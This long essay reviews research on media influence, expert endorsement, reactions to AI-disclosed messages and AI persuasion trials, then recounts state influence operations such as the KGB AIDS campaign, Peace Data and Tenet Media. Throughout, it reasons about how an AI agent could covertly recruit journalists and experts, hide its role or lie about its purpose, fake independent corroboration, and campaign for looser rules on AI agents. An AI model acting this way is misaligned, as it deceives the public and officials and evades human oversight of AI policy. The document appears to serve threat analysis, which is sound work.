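Journalists can change what people talk about even if they persuade nobody. To measure this effect, King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small US media outlets for *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). In 35 national experiments, groups of outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject the researchers had approved, such as an aspect of immigration or jobs, in a week the researchers chose at random. The researchers then compared those weeks with similar weeks without the articles to determine what the coverage had caused.

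Over the week of publication, Americans wrote about 13,166 additional Twitter posts on the broad policy area. That is 62.7% of one normal day's volume, or a rise of about 9% a day if spread evenly over the week. This is still a large response to a few articles in small outlets, and it was similar across the population subgroups the researchers examined. An AI agent might therefore considerably increase public discussion of a subject by interesting several small outlets in it at the same time. The experiment did not vary how much readers trusted the outlets, so it measures the effect of coverage but not of reputation.

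Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, came closer to isolating reputation. They worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. Visitors who volunteered for an experiment saw what looked like the site's normal homepage. It included one true or false item, presented either as an ordinary news story or as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, an outlet the researchers had invented. They ran the experiment four times, on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, with 3,251 to 4,296 people each time.

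Crime in Germany was falling at the time. Of the people who saw a news story saying so, 68.5% answered correctly when asked about the trend afterwards, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a news story saying that crime was rising, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the same two stories appeared as content from an unknown sponsor, the difference was 23.7 points, so the editors' apparent approval added about 10 points. The other three topics followed the same pattern. Neither the news stories nor the sponsored content had a detectable effect on political attitudes or policy preferences.

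The sponsored item appeared on Focus Online's own page, so it may have gained some credibility from the site. Volunteers also saw only the top of one page and answered questions immediately. Even so, a principal who only wanted readers to believe a false statistic could apparently get most of the effect by buying an advertisement, which needs no journalist and carries less risk of exposure.

*Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, found that people avoid news sources they don't recognise, but that once they read them, unknown local and foreign outlets persuade them about as well as established ones do. Readers judged the unfamiliar sources charitably and had fairly low trust in the familiar ones. A reputable outlet may therefore help mainly by getting people to open the article. The same could apply to an AI agent's email to an official,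 who might find it convincing if they read it but never open it.

Opinion pieces have a larger effect on attitudes than the short news items did. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) showed people either no column or one of five real columns, with the newspaper's logo and the author's byline and affiliation. All five argued for libertarian positions, and most were by scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that funded the payments to participants. The researchers recruited members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. They also emailed 32,498 people whom they considered policy professionals, including journalists, congressional staff and law professors. The samples, as corrected in a later note, *Errata*, were 3,571 members of the public and 2,181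 professionals.

The columns moved the public's opinions on their subjects by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. On a broader measure that combined several questions, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for the professionals. The professionals read only four of the five columns, and on those four their opinions moved about half as much as the public's. About half of the public's initial change remained after ten days, and it barely shrank further by day 30.

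The finding about professionals is more relevant to a campaign aimed at government, because the sample included people who help write laws. But fewer than 7% of those contacted took part, and they may have been unusually willing to consider new arguments. Coppock and colleagues also never varied the byline, so their results show the effect of reading a good column without separating the writer's reputation from the quality of the argument. If the argument accounted for most of the effect, the author's name would matter mainly in persuading an editor to print the piece.

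Organisations already pay for that kind of access. Former opinion editors at national newspapers ghost-write and place columns for chief executives, politicians and celebrities. Coppock and colleagues asked around and heard prices of $5,000 to $25,000 per column. A Yale University press release, *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), gives the researchers' estimate that a column costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. An AI system can cut the cost of writing to almost nothing, but it would still need a person whose name an editor will print.

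### Public figures who speak in their own voice

The best field evidence on prominent individuals comes from Indonesia. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a pro-vaccination campaign that the researchers ran on Twitter in 2015 and 2016 with 37 celebrities and 9 organisations, who had over 11 million followers between them. The researchers also recruited 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. An app picked messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved and posted them from the participants' accounts.

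The experiment used the way Twitter displayed reposts, which showed who wrote the original message and who had just passed it on, but nobody in between. Sometimes a celebrity's account posted a message directly, and sometimes it reposted the message from an ordinary user. When a follower of the celebrity then passed the message on, that follower's own audience saw the celebrity's name if the celebrity had posted it directly, but only the ordinary user's name if the celebrity had reposted it. In both cases the audience followed one of the celebrity's followers, and the messages came from the same set. Messages got 72% more likes and reposts when the audience could see the celebrity's name.

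This comparison could be flawed because the followers who chose to pass on celebrity posts may have differed from those who passed on other posts, and their audiences may have differed too. Alatas and colleagues checked this by having some participants' accounts repost messages at random. The effect in this much smaller group was at least as large but not statistically significant.

The celebrities' direct followers always knew the celebrity was involved, so the researchers could compare writing a message with passing it on. Messages that appeared to be the celebrity's own words got three times as many likes and reposts as those the celebrity passed on. Alatas and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the total celebrity effect to authorship, though this split is rough because it combines results from two different audiences.

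A researcher or official had supplied the wording of these messages, but followers responded to them as the celebrities' own words. The celebrities had agreed to let the app post for them and could veto any message, but none ever did. The cause was good and the celebrities had consented, but a principal with worse aims would want the same arrangement, because it would gain much more from an intermediary who restated its message as a personal opinion than from one who forwarded it with a credit.

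Crediting a source also reduced how far a message spread. When the app added a link to a health authority or the authority's account name, reposts fell by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people pass on information partly to show that they can recognise what is good, and that a visible source takes away that chance. Whatever the reason, even an honest public figure has an incentive to leave out where an idea came from in order to reach more people.

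The campaign had weaker effects away from Twitter. The researchers telephoned 2,441 followers of the participating accounts and found that about 15 additional campaign posts over a month made people 21% more likely to know the campaign's hashtag and 4% more likely to know that Indonesia makes its own vaccines, which matters for religious reasons because domestic vaccines are halal. Three other measures of knowledge didn't improve. The survey found no change in respondents' own vaccination decisions, though it was too small to rule one out.

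Marketing research finds a similar advantage for online personalities. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experimental studies and found that influencers significantly affect both engagement and purchase outcomes. Another meta-analysis, by Hayes, Golan and two co-authors, covered 39 experiments and 13,766 people and found that influencers outperform brand-only advertising and do about as well as celebrities. These results are weak evidence about policy messages, because buying a product is a much smaller commitment than changing one's view of a law.

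### Officials who speak against their own side

A politician's endorsement usually tells people little, because they expect politicians to support their own party. It should tell them more when the politician has an apparent reason to say the opposite. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested this on the false claim that President Obama's health-care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials.

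In May 2010, 1,701 American adults took part in a survey, and some of them read a news story about the law. One version contained only the rumour. Another added a correction from non-partisan organisations, including the American Medical Association. Two more versions followed that correction with a quotation dismissing the rumour, one from a Republican senator and the other from a Democratic congressman. A control group read no story. Because the versions differed by only a few lines, Berinsky concentrated on the 876 people who had passed two checks that they were reading carefully.

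| What attentive readers saw | Share who rejected the rumour |
|---|---|
| No story | 57% |
| Rumour only | 46% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 60% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 69% |

The Republican's correction worked best, among both Democratic and Republican readers, but neither its lead over the Democrat's nor its lead over the non-partisan one was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the full sample, which included careless readers, the three corrections did about equally well. Among people who read the Republican's correction and answered both surveys, rejection fell from 68% to 58% after a week, about the same level as among people who had read no story. These results suggest, but don't establish, that a correction is more persuasive when the speaker goes against his own side, and any advantage may be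 brief.

If the advantage is real, it affects whom a campaign would try to recruit. An AI system campaigning for looser rules for AI agents would gain more from the support of a well-known critic of the industry than from the support of an AI company executive. The critic would be harder to persuade, but readers would take the critic's agreement more seriously.

### Why an endorsement counts as evidence

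Readers who can't check a claim themselves have good reason to listen to an expert, because a competent and honest expert endorses true claims more often than false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how much one endorsement should raise their confidence in the claim, and what happens when some experts have been recruited.

Let *h* be the chance that an honest expert endorses the claim if it is true, and *f* the chance that they endorse it if it is false. Let *r* be the chance that someone has recruited the expert, who then endorses the claim either way. An expert counts as recruited if their endorsement doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. This includes experts who aren't corrupt but whom an AI agent could have persuaded equally well of the opposite.

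If the claim is true, the expert endorses it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*h*. If it is false, the probability is *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the endorsement as evidence:

likelihood ratio = [*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] / [*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% belief, or odds of 1 to 9, and that *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.1. If nobody recruits experts, the ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 9 and belief rises to 40%. If *r* is 0.3, the top of the fraction is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 and the bottom is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. The ratio is only 1.95, and belief rises to about 18%.

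| Chance that the expert was recruited | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 18% |

Even a small chance that an expert has been recruited makes an endorsement much weaker evidence. Honest experts seldom endorse false claims, so at *r* = 0.1, recruits account for more than half of the false endorsements that readers see. Endorsements from more careful experts lose even more of their value. If *f* were 0.01, an endorsement would raise belief from 10% to 87% without recruitment, but only to 21% at *r* = 0.3. Even experts who were infallible when honest could raise belief only to 27% at *r* = 0.3.

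The same formula supports Berinsky's interest in unlikely speakers, which *Rumors and Health Care Reform* draws from political scientist Randall Calvert's model of biased advisers. A critic of the AI industry might endorse a pro-industry claim 30% of the time when it is true but only 2% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 15, so a single endorsement raises the probability the reader gives the claim from 10% to 62.5%. The critic endorses such claims less often than a typical expert would, but each endorsement is much stronger evidence.

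Several endorsements should count for more than one if the experts reached their views separately. With no recruitment, three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which raises belief from 10% to 96%. If two of the experts are repeating the third, belief should rise to just 40%. Readers who don't know that the endorsements share a source will be 96% sure of claims that are true only 40% of the time. This can happen even when every expert is honest and readers reason correctly from what they can see. An AI agent could cause this error without lying by sending one argument to three specialists in different words.

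Agreement among experts can even be a bad sign. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one campaign has recruited all three experts, and that otherwise they judge independently. Three endorsements then raise belief in the claim to only 14%, less than one endorsement would. This is because three honest experts seldom all endorse the same claim, even a true one, so unanimity is mostly evidence of a campaign.

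A campaign can also get a misleading endorsement without recruiting anyone, by asking many honest experts and publicising whichever one agrees. If an agent sends a false claim to ten experts who judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly endorsing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A true claim would almost certainly get at least one endorsement. A reader who initially thought the claim 10% likely to be true should therefore raise that only to about 15% if they know ten experts were asked, but would raise it to 40% if they saw only the endorsement. Human lobbyists can do the same, but more slowly.

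These calculations describe an ideal reader, and real readers err in both directions. The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment gave *Pravda*'s argument more weight after four weeks, although *Pravda* had not become more reliable. An unknown sponsor changed the German readers' beliefs by nearly 24 points. Such readers would probably discount an expert too little if recruitment were common but hidden.

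Once recruitment becomes widely known, honest experts lose credibility. Readers cannot distinguish a specialist who has never heard from an AI agent from one who has taken an agent's argument on trust, so they discount both. An honest specialist's endorsement of a true claim, which would once have raised belief to 40%, now raises it to 18%. Stating that nobody prompted or paid for the work can help only if readers believe it, and experiments on conflict-of-interest disclosure test how readers react to such statements. Schroeder and colleagues thought some operators might welcome discovery. Such an operator could weaken warnings about AI agents by recruiting a few experts clumsily and letting reporters find out.

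## How people respond when they know a message comes from an AI

An AI agent can send messages under its own name, so how much it gains from a human spokesperson depends on how much more the same words achieve when they come from a trusted person instead of a known AI. The experimental results seem to conflict. People trust professionals less for admitting that they used AI, but labelling an argument as AI-written hardly changes how persuasive it is.

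### The cost of admitting to AI help

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study management and marketing, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how people react when somebody discloses using AI for a task. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, disclosure consistently lowered trust, by between 16% and 20% in the tasks for which the university gives figures. In a grading experiment described in Glessmer's (2025) reading notes on the study, students trusted a teacher who admitted to using AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant or one who said nothing. Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*, reports that trust still fell when the disclosure was softened by adding that a human had reviewed the work, and that it fell even for a scheduling email.

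In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job the way it should be done. Participants in their main experiment read a description of a person at work. Disclosing AI use lowered trust by making the person's way of working seem less typical and the person seem less committed and less authentic.

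These complaints are about a human who was expected to do the work. An agent that says it is an AI doesn't break that expectation, and Glessmer quotes the original study as finding that people trust a person who discloses AI use even less than an autonomous AI doing the same task. The 16–20% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much trust an agent loses by identifying itself. It is a better estimate of how much an expert might lose by crediting an agent, although an expert who got only an idea from an AI has delegated less of the work than a teacher who had one grade a test.

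Experts therefore have another reason to keep quiet about an AI's contribution, besides the loss of reach that Alatas and colleagues found when posts credited a source. But the University of Arizona also reports that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use, so silence is risky too. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 people, found a similar trade-off. Disclosing at the start that AI had generated a message made it less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Revealing it afterwards substantially damaged trust in the source. When nobody disclosed anything, audiences did not suspect AI, so an expert who cared only about being believed, and thought discovery unlikely, would say nothing.

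Disclosing AI use does not always lower trust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two experiments in which players wrote messages to win a partner's trust in a game with real stakes. Partners mostly did not trust players less after learning that AI had helped with the writing. The paper suggests that people may already assume others use these tools, so disclosure only confirms what they expected. If that is right, the loss of trust Schilke and Reimann measured should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

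### Labelled arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether people agreed with an argument, rather than whether they trusted a person. In July 2024 they showed each of 1,601 Americans a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who had written it.

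In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The message did 1.04 points worse with the AI label than with the human one, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points worse to 0.80 better). It did no worse with the AI label than with no label. Nearly all the readers who saw the AI label believed it. Excluding people who had not believed their label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older readers reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. A small penalty from the AI label is therefore quite possible, but a large one is unlikely for messages of this kind.

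The human label described the author only as a policy expert, without giving a name, so the comparison does not show how an AI would fare against a specialist readers already knew and respected. Labels may also affect beliefs about accuracy more than Gallegos and colleagues found. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports this effect, along with limited effects on anything else. There is little evidence on journalism. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review, found ten studies with evidence on disclosure, and few of them separated the effect of disclosure from the effect of authorship.

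A more recent experiment suggests why a bare label does so little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, modelled on the European Union's new transparency rules. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and a direction to hide its aim of persuading.

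| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. They learned more from the chatbot's instructions, and those who read them argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose from the effect of learning that it was ordered to hide that purpose.

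An argument seems to lose little of its effect when readers know it comes from an AI, but it loses about half when they know it comes from somebody's advocate. An agent with a hidden backer could conceal both facts by persuading a professor to make its argument in a column. But it could also admit to being an AI and lie about its purpose, which is much less work. So winning over a professor is worth the extra effort mainly when readers would ask who runs the agent and refuse to go on without an answer.

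### Trust and agreement can move separately

Warning labels may lower trust in an AI system more than they reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that agreed too readily with its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain AI label did not change their perceptions of the system. Explicit warnings about its sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which labelling an author as an AI user made the author seem less qualified but did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text.

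So a person can think less of a sender and still accept the argument. This is easiest when the message includes its reasons, because readers can judge them without relying on the sender. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that AI labels had less effect on their own messages than they would on most, because those messages were logical and full of evidence. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI systems start writing more personal, human-sounding appeals.

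### Persuasion in conversation

The largest trials of AI persuasion use live conversations, and most come from one group of researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The trials differ in what participants knew about their conversation partner.

| Trial | What participants knew | Effect compared with a neutral conversation or no persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*; 76,977 people | The consent form said they might talk to an AI | Opinions moved 9.4 points in the average condition and 15.9 in the most persuasive ones |
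| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*; 14,779 people | The researchers paid them to engage with an AI system | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed a real petition |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*; 6,923 people | The researchers did not say whether the partner was human or AI | AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did |

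The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses for outdoing the AI. Because participants did not know who was persuading them, the trial shows how well AI argues only when it is not identified. Other evidence suggests that identifying the AI would not have changed much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues that found dialogue about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

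The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 55 words a message, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had since trained against it.

An agent that speaks through a columnist gives up much of the advantage of long, fast replies. It can use them to win over the columnist, but the columnist's readers get one fixed text, and the agent can't answer their objections. In the 2025 trials, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. People who would happily talk to the agent for ten minutes might therefore be easier to persuade directly, while the columnist is useful for reaching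 everybody else.

These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations with debaters and other persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A principal that wanted the changes in opinion to last until a vote or a ruling would probably need to reach the same people repeatedly, which is easier for a columnist with regular readers than for an unknown sender.

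### Agreeing and acting

Officials can agree with a message without acting on it, and the petition trials suggest that persuading people to act is a separate problem from changing their opinions. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, there was almost no relationship between how much a combination raised support for a petition and how many signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Signatures rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who did not.

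An agent might therefore make some progress without a spokesperson by writing to officials who already agree with it and asking for something small. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the acts they measured required little of participants. Amending a rule requires much more of an official, because colleagues and opponents will ask for the reasons. An official who can cite a respected specialist has a better answer than one who can cite only an email from an AI, even if both sources give the same reasons. None of these trials tested a decision that participants would have to defend in public.

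### Where a human voice would matter most

In all of these trials, participants had agreed to take part and had the message put in front of them. A journalist or official first decides whether to open it. The average effect on everyone who receives a message is therefore

average effect = share of recipients who read it × change in opinion among those who read it

The label experiments measure only how persuasive a message is once someone reads it. In the data from Gallegos and colleagues, the largest advantage for the human label within the 95% confidence interval was 2.89 points, or about 30% of the average shift. If a human sender got twice as many recipients to read the message, its effect would double. If an official opened one in twenty emails from self-declared agents and half of those from specialists they knew, the same message would have ten times the effect coming from a specialist,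 even if it were no more persuasive. Those opening rates are invented, but they show how easily a difference in access could outweigh a difference in credibility.

The trials offer little direct evidence on access, meaning whether people would engage with a disclosed AI at all. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to have at least two exchanges with the chatbot, and they point out that their design can't show whether disclosure would stop people from starting. One self-declared agent told Pachal that it had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations and received a single reply, from Pachal himself. This is suggestive, but it is only one case. Identity checks can also limit access. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messaging systems and platforms increasingly use authentication, which may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience. A trusted person can forward a message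 past such barriers, or mention it in a meeting the agent could not attend.

Attention also matters once somebody has opened the message. Conversations in the trials against debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues had warned in 2025 that people may not sustain long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. A busy official might give an unknown sender half a minute. A familiar name could hold the official's attention long enough for the argument to have an effect. If so, a short introduction from the specialist might help the agent nearly as much as a full endorsement.

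A human speaker should also help with claims the audience can't check, such as an account of a closed meeting or a judgement based on years of practice. Listeners have to rely on the speaker for such claims, so if they trust the speaker less, they could also believe the claim less. The trials only partly support this idea. In the conversations with debaters and AI systems, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. It seems that ordinary people often believe a stranger's factual claims without verifying them.

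Reporters and officials have more reason to be careful, because they have to answer for what they repeat. A named expert can answer their questions and has a reputation to lose if the claim is false. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and that the AI's advantage may not hold against people an audience already knows and trusts.

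## How states have spoken through journalists, experts and officials

Governments have long spread their messages through people an audience already trusts, by paying, deceiving or encouraging them. Archives, court filings and the accounts of deceived writers and editors document several of these operations in detail. These records are the best available guide to what an AI agent would have to do to get people to speak for it, and to what might expose it.

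### A scientist with a theory of his own

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB used as a front for disinformation, printed an anonymous letter on its front page. The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that the Pentagon had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, a Maryland base that houses the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases. Soviet outlets did not run the story until 1985, according to Wanless and Walters. That September the KGB cabled Bulgarian intelligence to ask for help spreading it, citing reports in the Indian press as evidence. The KGB was probably referring to the letter it had planted. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who reproduce the cable in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, call the cable the first archival proof of the campaign.

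Jakob Segal, a retired Soviet-East German biologist, gave the claim the authority that an anonymous letter lacked. He and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, wrote a study arguing that US military researchers had built HIV out of two other viruses, one of which infects sheep. The study circulated as a brochure in Harare, Zimbabwe, in August and September 1986, at a summit of governments that belonged to neither Cold War bloc. In *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB's Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview in The MIT Press Reader, Selvage says that African journalists reported the findings and that the story reached newspapers in India and around the world within weeks. Many Western scientists were arguing, correctly, that HIV had come from African primates. Many Africans took this as an attempt to blame them, so they were receptive to a respectable scientist who placed the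 origin in Maryland.

Soon people with no connection to the KGB were repeating the claim. Britain's *Sunday Express* interviewed Segal in October 1986. In a memo quoted by SPID.Center, the KGB noted with satisfaction that the paper had picked up the story "without our pushing" and made it more believable. In 1987 the *CBS Evening News* reported the Soviet accusation to American viewers without asking the US government for a response.

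Historians disagree about whether anyone directed Segal. Selvage and Nehring found that by the summer of 1986 an officer of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had registered one or both of the Segals as "contact persons". Contact persons did not necessarily know they were dealing with the Stasi, though the two historians think Jakob Segal knew or could have guessed. The Stasi also gave him at least one piece of advice on his study before the Harare summit, but nobody knows whether he took it. A senior Stasi officer told the Bulgarians that his service had steered Segal towards the subject, but Segal always said he had started on his own in the summer of 1985.

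Geissler and Sprinkle (2019), by contrast, conclude in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* that Segal reworked and spread the story without direction from the KGB, the Stasi or the East German leadership. They write that the Stasi had trouble keeping track of him, and that some officers feared he would harm the country's scientific and economic interests. Three officers did try to promote the story, but late and ineptly. Geissler and Sprinkle had reached a similar conclusion in *Disinformation squared* (2013). A German appeal court found that earlier analysis persuasive in 2017, when a filmmaker sued over the allegation that the Stasi had helped fund his documentary.

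The evidence that Segal was directed is weak. It rests partly on what Stasi officers told an allied service, and they had reason to take credit for a man who was already useful. About 90% of the files of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, so the question may never be settled. But the KGB did not need to direct Segal, because it benefited from his study whether or not he knew of its interest. An AI agent could benefit in the same way from an expert who was already inclined toward the view it wanted to spread. It could send him a few helpful papers without directing him further.

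A working group in the Reagan administration publicised examples of Soviet disinformation, and by November 1987 Moscow had disavowed the AIDS story. In 1992, Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role. But the claim persisted. Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, and his health minister came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS they had found on the internet, including the one about Fort Detrick. Their government delayed effective treatment, which by one estimate contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths.

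It is unclear how much of that harm the Soviet campaign caused. In 1983, some gay Americans had already accused their government of making the virus, with no help from Moscow, and the KGB mainly added the name of the laboratory. Mbeki had also read theories from other sources. Researchers have linked belief in AIDS conspiracies to risky sex and to avoiding tests and medication, but nobody has measured how many people would have held those beliefs without the KGB or Segal.

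### Freelancers who needed the work

The KGB was lucky to have Segal, but Russia's Internet Research Agency had to look for people with suitable opinions to write for Peace Data, the fake news site described earlier. It found them among writers who were short of money.

The operation first built up a history of articles on the site. Nimmo, François and colleagues analysed the network in *IRA Again*, after Facebook shared it with them and before Facebook removed it. They found that the earliest articles dated from December 2019 and came from established left-wing and anti-Western websites. Original English articles started in mid-March 2020. By then the site had a recognisable political stance, and it later had six staff members with AI-generated faces. Its recruiters advertised on freelance marketplaces. One advertisement offered a fixed $75 an article and asked for at least ten writers "with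 the lowest rates".

They also approached people directly. According to CNN's *How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped* (2020), Jack Delaney, a 26-year-old writer in Brooklyn, had recently lost his day job when an editor called "Alex Lacusta" sent him a private Twitter message in July. Lacusta said he had seen Delaney's articles on other sites and offered him a regular paid column.

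Some recruits did check the site. In CounterPunch (2020), a Peace Data writer recalls looking at its articles and contributors, and being reassured to find left-wing journalists and people with verified Twitter accounts. Lacusta then lowered the rate to between $100 and $150 and, to make up for it, offered a regular column on any anti-war, anti-corruption or environmentalist subject. A deceived intermediary can help to deceive the next one, because the first few writers had only the site's claims about itself to rely on, while later ones could see real colleagues who had apparently found nothing wrong.

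Between February and August 2020, the site published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, some of them copied. Only about 5% of the English articles focused on the US election or its candidates. Most attacked Western wars, corruption and the excesses of capitalism, and many of the writers probably believed what they wrote. Nimmo and colleagues think the operation was building a left-wing audience that it could then turn away from Joe Biden. The editors asked some writers to share their articles and offer them to any mainstream outlets they had ties to, so the $75 or $250 they were paid was partly for their contacts.

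Few people read the articles. Of 323 that Wanless and Walters checked, 96% had fewer than 100 shares on social media and 66% had fewer than ten. The English Facebook page had 198 likes. The Arabic page had about 14,000, but some of these look bought. One post got eight likes, and the next day a post with nearly the same text got over 9,600.

The FBI tipped off Facebook, which announced on 1 September 2020 that it had removed the network. More than twenty journalists then learned whom they had been working for, including Laura Walters, who co-wrote the Carnegie article on the operation. The writer in CounterPunch found out from a reporter's direct message. Six of the writers spoke to Reuters, which also reviewed emails from the site, for a story that The Business Standard carried as *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign by promise of easy money*. Nimmo and colleagues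 point out that using real writers helped hide the operation but also created "a pool of witnesses".

### Famous commentators and an invented investor

Four years later, US prosecutors described a scheme that paid far more to recruit people who already had an audience. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charges two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding and directing a media company in Tennessee, which CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies as Tenet Media. These are allegations, and both defendants were at large when the department announced the charges in *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*.

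According to the indictment, Tenet's two founders knew where the money came from. They had worked for RT before, and in private messages they called their investors "the Russians". When a payment was late, one of them searched Google for the time in Moscow. But they told the commentators that the money came from a private investor in Western Europe named Eduard Grigoriann, who did not exist.

Two of the commentators, with 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers, asked who "Grigoriann" was. The second wanted to know more about the company and had a call with him. The first insisted on seeing a profile or an article before continuing. After more than two months, the founder sent him a one-page CV that listed senior posts at a multinational bank. His recorded objection was to the phrase "social justice", which seemed out of place in a conservative venture. The bank's US affiliate had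 no record of such an employee, and a Google search for the name found nobody. The first commentator signed anyway, for $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus, and made about 130 videos. The second got $100,000 a video.

Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) calls the commentators unwitting, and some of them said after the indictment that they were victims and had kept control of their own shows. This is consistent with the indictment, which says that RT's employees and the founders deceived the two commentators and does not accuse RT of scripting them. But they had reason to suspect more than the CV. The founder had warned the investor's representative that advertising and sponsors would be very unlikely to cover such fees, and the investor went ahead anyway. Anyone who knew the audience figures could have made the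 same calculation and asked what the investor wanted in return.

The money also seems to have bought attention for other material. One of the RT employees, working under false names, supplied about 841 video clips, which Tenet's staff routinely posted. She also pressed the founder to have the commentators share the company's posts with their own followers. A producer complained that one clip, of an American political commentator visiting a Russian grocery store, felt like "overt shilling", but agreed to post it. After a terrorist attack in Moscow in March 2024, the RT employee asked for a video that would point to Ukraine and the United States, although ISIS had reportedly claimed responsibility. The founder reported that a third commentator was "happy to cover it". The indictment does not say whether that commentator knew who had asked for the video.

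Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. RT's transfers totaled about $9.7 million, roughly 61 cents per YouTube view, and about $8.7 million of that went to three commentators' production companies. Counting views on other platforms would lower the cost per view. Nobody has published a measurement of whether the videos changed any viewer's mind, and many viewers already followed and agreed with the commentators.

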